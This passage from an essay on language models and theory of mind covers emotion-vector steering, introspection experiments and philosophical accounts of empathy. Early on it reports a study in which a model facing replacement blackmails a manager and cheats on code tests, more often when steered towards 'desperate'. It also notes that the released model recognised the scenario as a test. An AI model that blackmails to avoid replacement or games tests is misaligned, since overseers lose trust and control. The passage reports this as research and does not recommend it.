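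These vectors respond to what a situation means. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when he had taken 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose, than when he had taken 1,000 mg. He says he feels great in both cases, so the vector doesn't simply reflect his stated feelings.

The researchers then added emotion vectors to the model's activations, or subtracted them, while it worked. In one test, the model plays a company's AI assistant and reads emails showing that another system will soon replace it, and that the manager in charge of the change is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution can, but a trick that fails on other lists will pass the tests. The figures show how often the model blackmailed the manager or used such a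 trick when the change was 5% of the activations' average size:

| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

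These vectors affect the model's actions as well as its tone. In one example, the model cheated under the "desperate" vector without writing anything that sounded desperate. A small push towards anger made blackmail more common, but with a large one the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, much as a person in a rage might.

Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on how people act when they have an emotion and driven by internal representations of that emotion. They decline to conclude that the model feels anything, and say that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in people. Stanford's Luo Lab likewise considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about the brain's.

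Unlike human emotions, the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers tried to find a direction that tracked a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation. They had some success on dialogues like those they had used to find it, but in ordinary documents it responded to text with little emotional content. The model may instead recover an emotion from earlier text when that emotion becomes relevant again.

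For simulation theory, it matters more whether the model uses the same states for itself and for others. It does to some extent, since emotion vectors derived from stories about fictional characters changed the assistant's behavior. The researchers also built vectors from dialogues and found one set for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the assistant. So the model uses much the same direction when it processes a sad user's message as when it writes a sad line for the assistant. While it writes the assistant's reply, it represents the user's sadness along a different direction, which also seems to reflect how the assistant might react.

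A simulation theorist could compare this to someone who catches a friend's mood while listening and then steps back to answer. But on Goldman's account, people use their own fear to understand other people's. The model apparently developed in the opposite order, since it first learned about emotions from text by and about people and later used that knowledge to play the assistant. This looks more like Dennett's example of pretending to be a bridge, which relies on what one already knows about bridges, except that the model's pretence now affects how the assistant behaves.

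Researchers could test for a common state much as Adolphs and colleagues tested the woman who felt little fear. They could suppress the "afraid" vector and check whether the model becomes both less cautious and worse at recognising fear in others. If both changed, both would depend on the same state. Even then, that state might only be the model's concept of fear, which it could need for both without being in anything like fear.

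### Recognising one's own state

On Goldman's account, the person who simulates Tees also has to identify the state she ends up in. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can identify their own states. He recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before it had written anything that could have let it infer that a thought had been injected.

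Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in reporting an injected thought about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models he tested reported one. He accepts that much of what a model says about an injected thought, such as that it is "overly intense", may be made up. He also doesn't claim to have shown directly that the model represents its own state as a state, which his definition of introspection requires.

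In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's answer. The model later said it was an accident. But when he also added a vector for bread to the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as its intended answer. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, though altering those activations can mislead it.

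Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection worked best when a model was playing its trained assistant character. They conclude that training after the text-prediction stage largely brings out the ability.

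Someone who could tell that her mood had changed, but not whether she was annoyed or ashamed, couldn't use Goldman's method to find out how Tees feels. The open models seem to have a similar limitation. But artificially injected concepts may be harder to identify than states that arise normally, so these experiments could underestimate what models can do. The limitation also matters less on Gordon's account, because he doesn't think the simulator needs to identify her own state. A state representing disappointment could lead a model to write "let down" without the model first noticing that state.

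### Seeing that someone is angry

Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi object that theory theorists and simulation theorists both treat other minds as hidden. In their view, we can often perceive someone's anger in her clenched jaw and raised voice, because the expression is part of the anger. We don't have to perceive all of it, just as we can see a house when only its front is visible. Gallagher also stresses that we usually meet people as partners in a conversation or a task, and that babies respond to faces and voices long before they could plausibly have a theory of mind.

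Critics reply that seeing anger in a clenched jaw may depend on unconscious inference, and that an actor can clench his jaw without being angry. The account also works better for emotions than for beliefs, since nobody can see from Tom's face that he thinks the bus leaves at 7.

Yirmiya and Fonagy describe a study that fits Gallagher's emphasis on taking part. Some mothers went through a stressful experience before interacting with their babies. Trained observers saw no difference between how these mothers and unstressed mothers behaved, but the stressed mothers' babies were more distressed. The babies evidently responded to something the observers missed, but they could have done so without knowing that their mothers were stressed.

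A model trained only on text has no faces or voices to perceive, but a woman can learn from a letter that her brother is angry, so direct perception can't be the only way to know what people feel. A reader may even see the writer's joy directly in a message like "I GOT THE JOB!!!" But a reader has to know about Sunday to suspect disappointment in the friend's "I'm fine. Talk whenever."

Gallagher accepts that people also need other methods, including one that depends partly on language. He and Daniel Hutto argue that children learn to explain people's actions by their reasons largely through stories. A model has processed far more stories than any child has heard. However, Gallagher and Hutto have in mind stories that a child discusses with adults who already understand her and do things with her, and text prediction doesn't give a model that kind of interaction.

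### Empathy and relationships

Besides cognitive and affective empathy, Yirmiya and Fonagy discuss motivational empathy, the effort and sustained attention that someone devotes to another person. In the research they cite, AI replies often matched or exceeded human ones in cognitive empathy but scored lower in affective and motivational empathy. People in emotionally difficult situations were also willing to wait much longer for a human reply rather than accept an immediate one from an AI.

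Yirmiya and Fonagy think that therapeutic understanding requires a relationship between two minds. The patient and therapist each think about how the other sees them, and together they can reach an understanding that neither had alone. Yirmiya and Fonagy call this shared state the "We-mode". When a therapist misunderstands a patient, acknowledging it and repairing the relationship can strengthen his trust. Yirmiya and Fonagy describe an AI's misunderstanding as only a mechanical error, because no mind has failed to understand another.

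Most of this concerns trust and caring more than knowledge. Their central notion, epistemic trust, is a person's willingness to learn from someone who seems authentic and reliable. A patient might trust a charming friend who hardly understands him more than a therapist who understands him well. Similarly, TAP Magazine's *Skin in the Game* says that change in psychoanalysis depends on the presence of another person who can be affected. This may be true, but a therapist can be right about a patient's anger without being able to help him with it, as a doctor can diagnose an illness she can't cure.

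Yirmiya and Fonagy say that AI has trouble understanding nuanced mental states, especially in negative emotional contexts, partly because it lacks experience. To show this, researchers would have to rule out other possible causes, such as how developers train models to respond to distressed users.

Relationships help people know one another by providing evidence. For example, when the user misread the friend's moods, she presumably said so. A model with saved notes could gain some evidence of this kind about the user, but about the friend only if the user reports how she reacted.

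Some philosophers distinguish knowing facts about a person from knowing the person. A biographer may know more facts about Abraham Lincoln than his neighbours did, but unlike them, she never knew him. Matthew Benton argues that knowing someone in this sense requires two people to treat each other as persons. A model has no such relationship with the friend, but neither does an advice columnist who reads the user's letter, and she may still have good reason to think that the friend feels let down.
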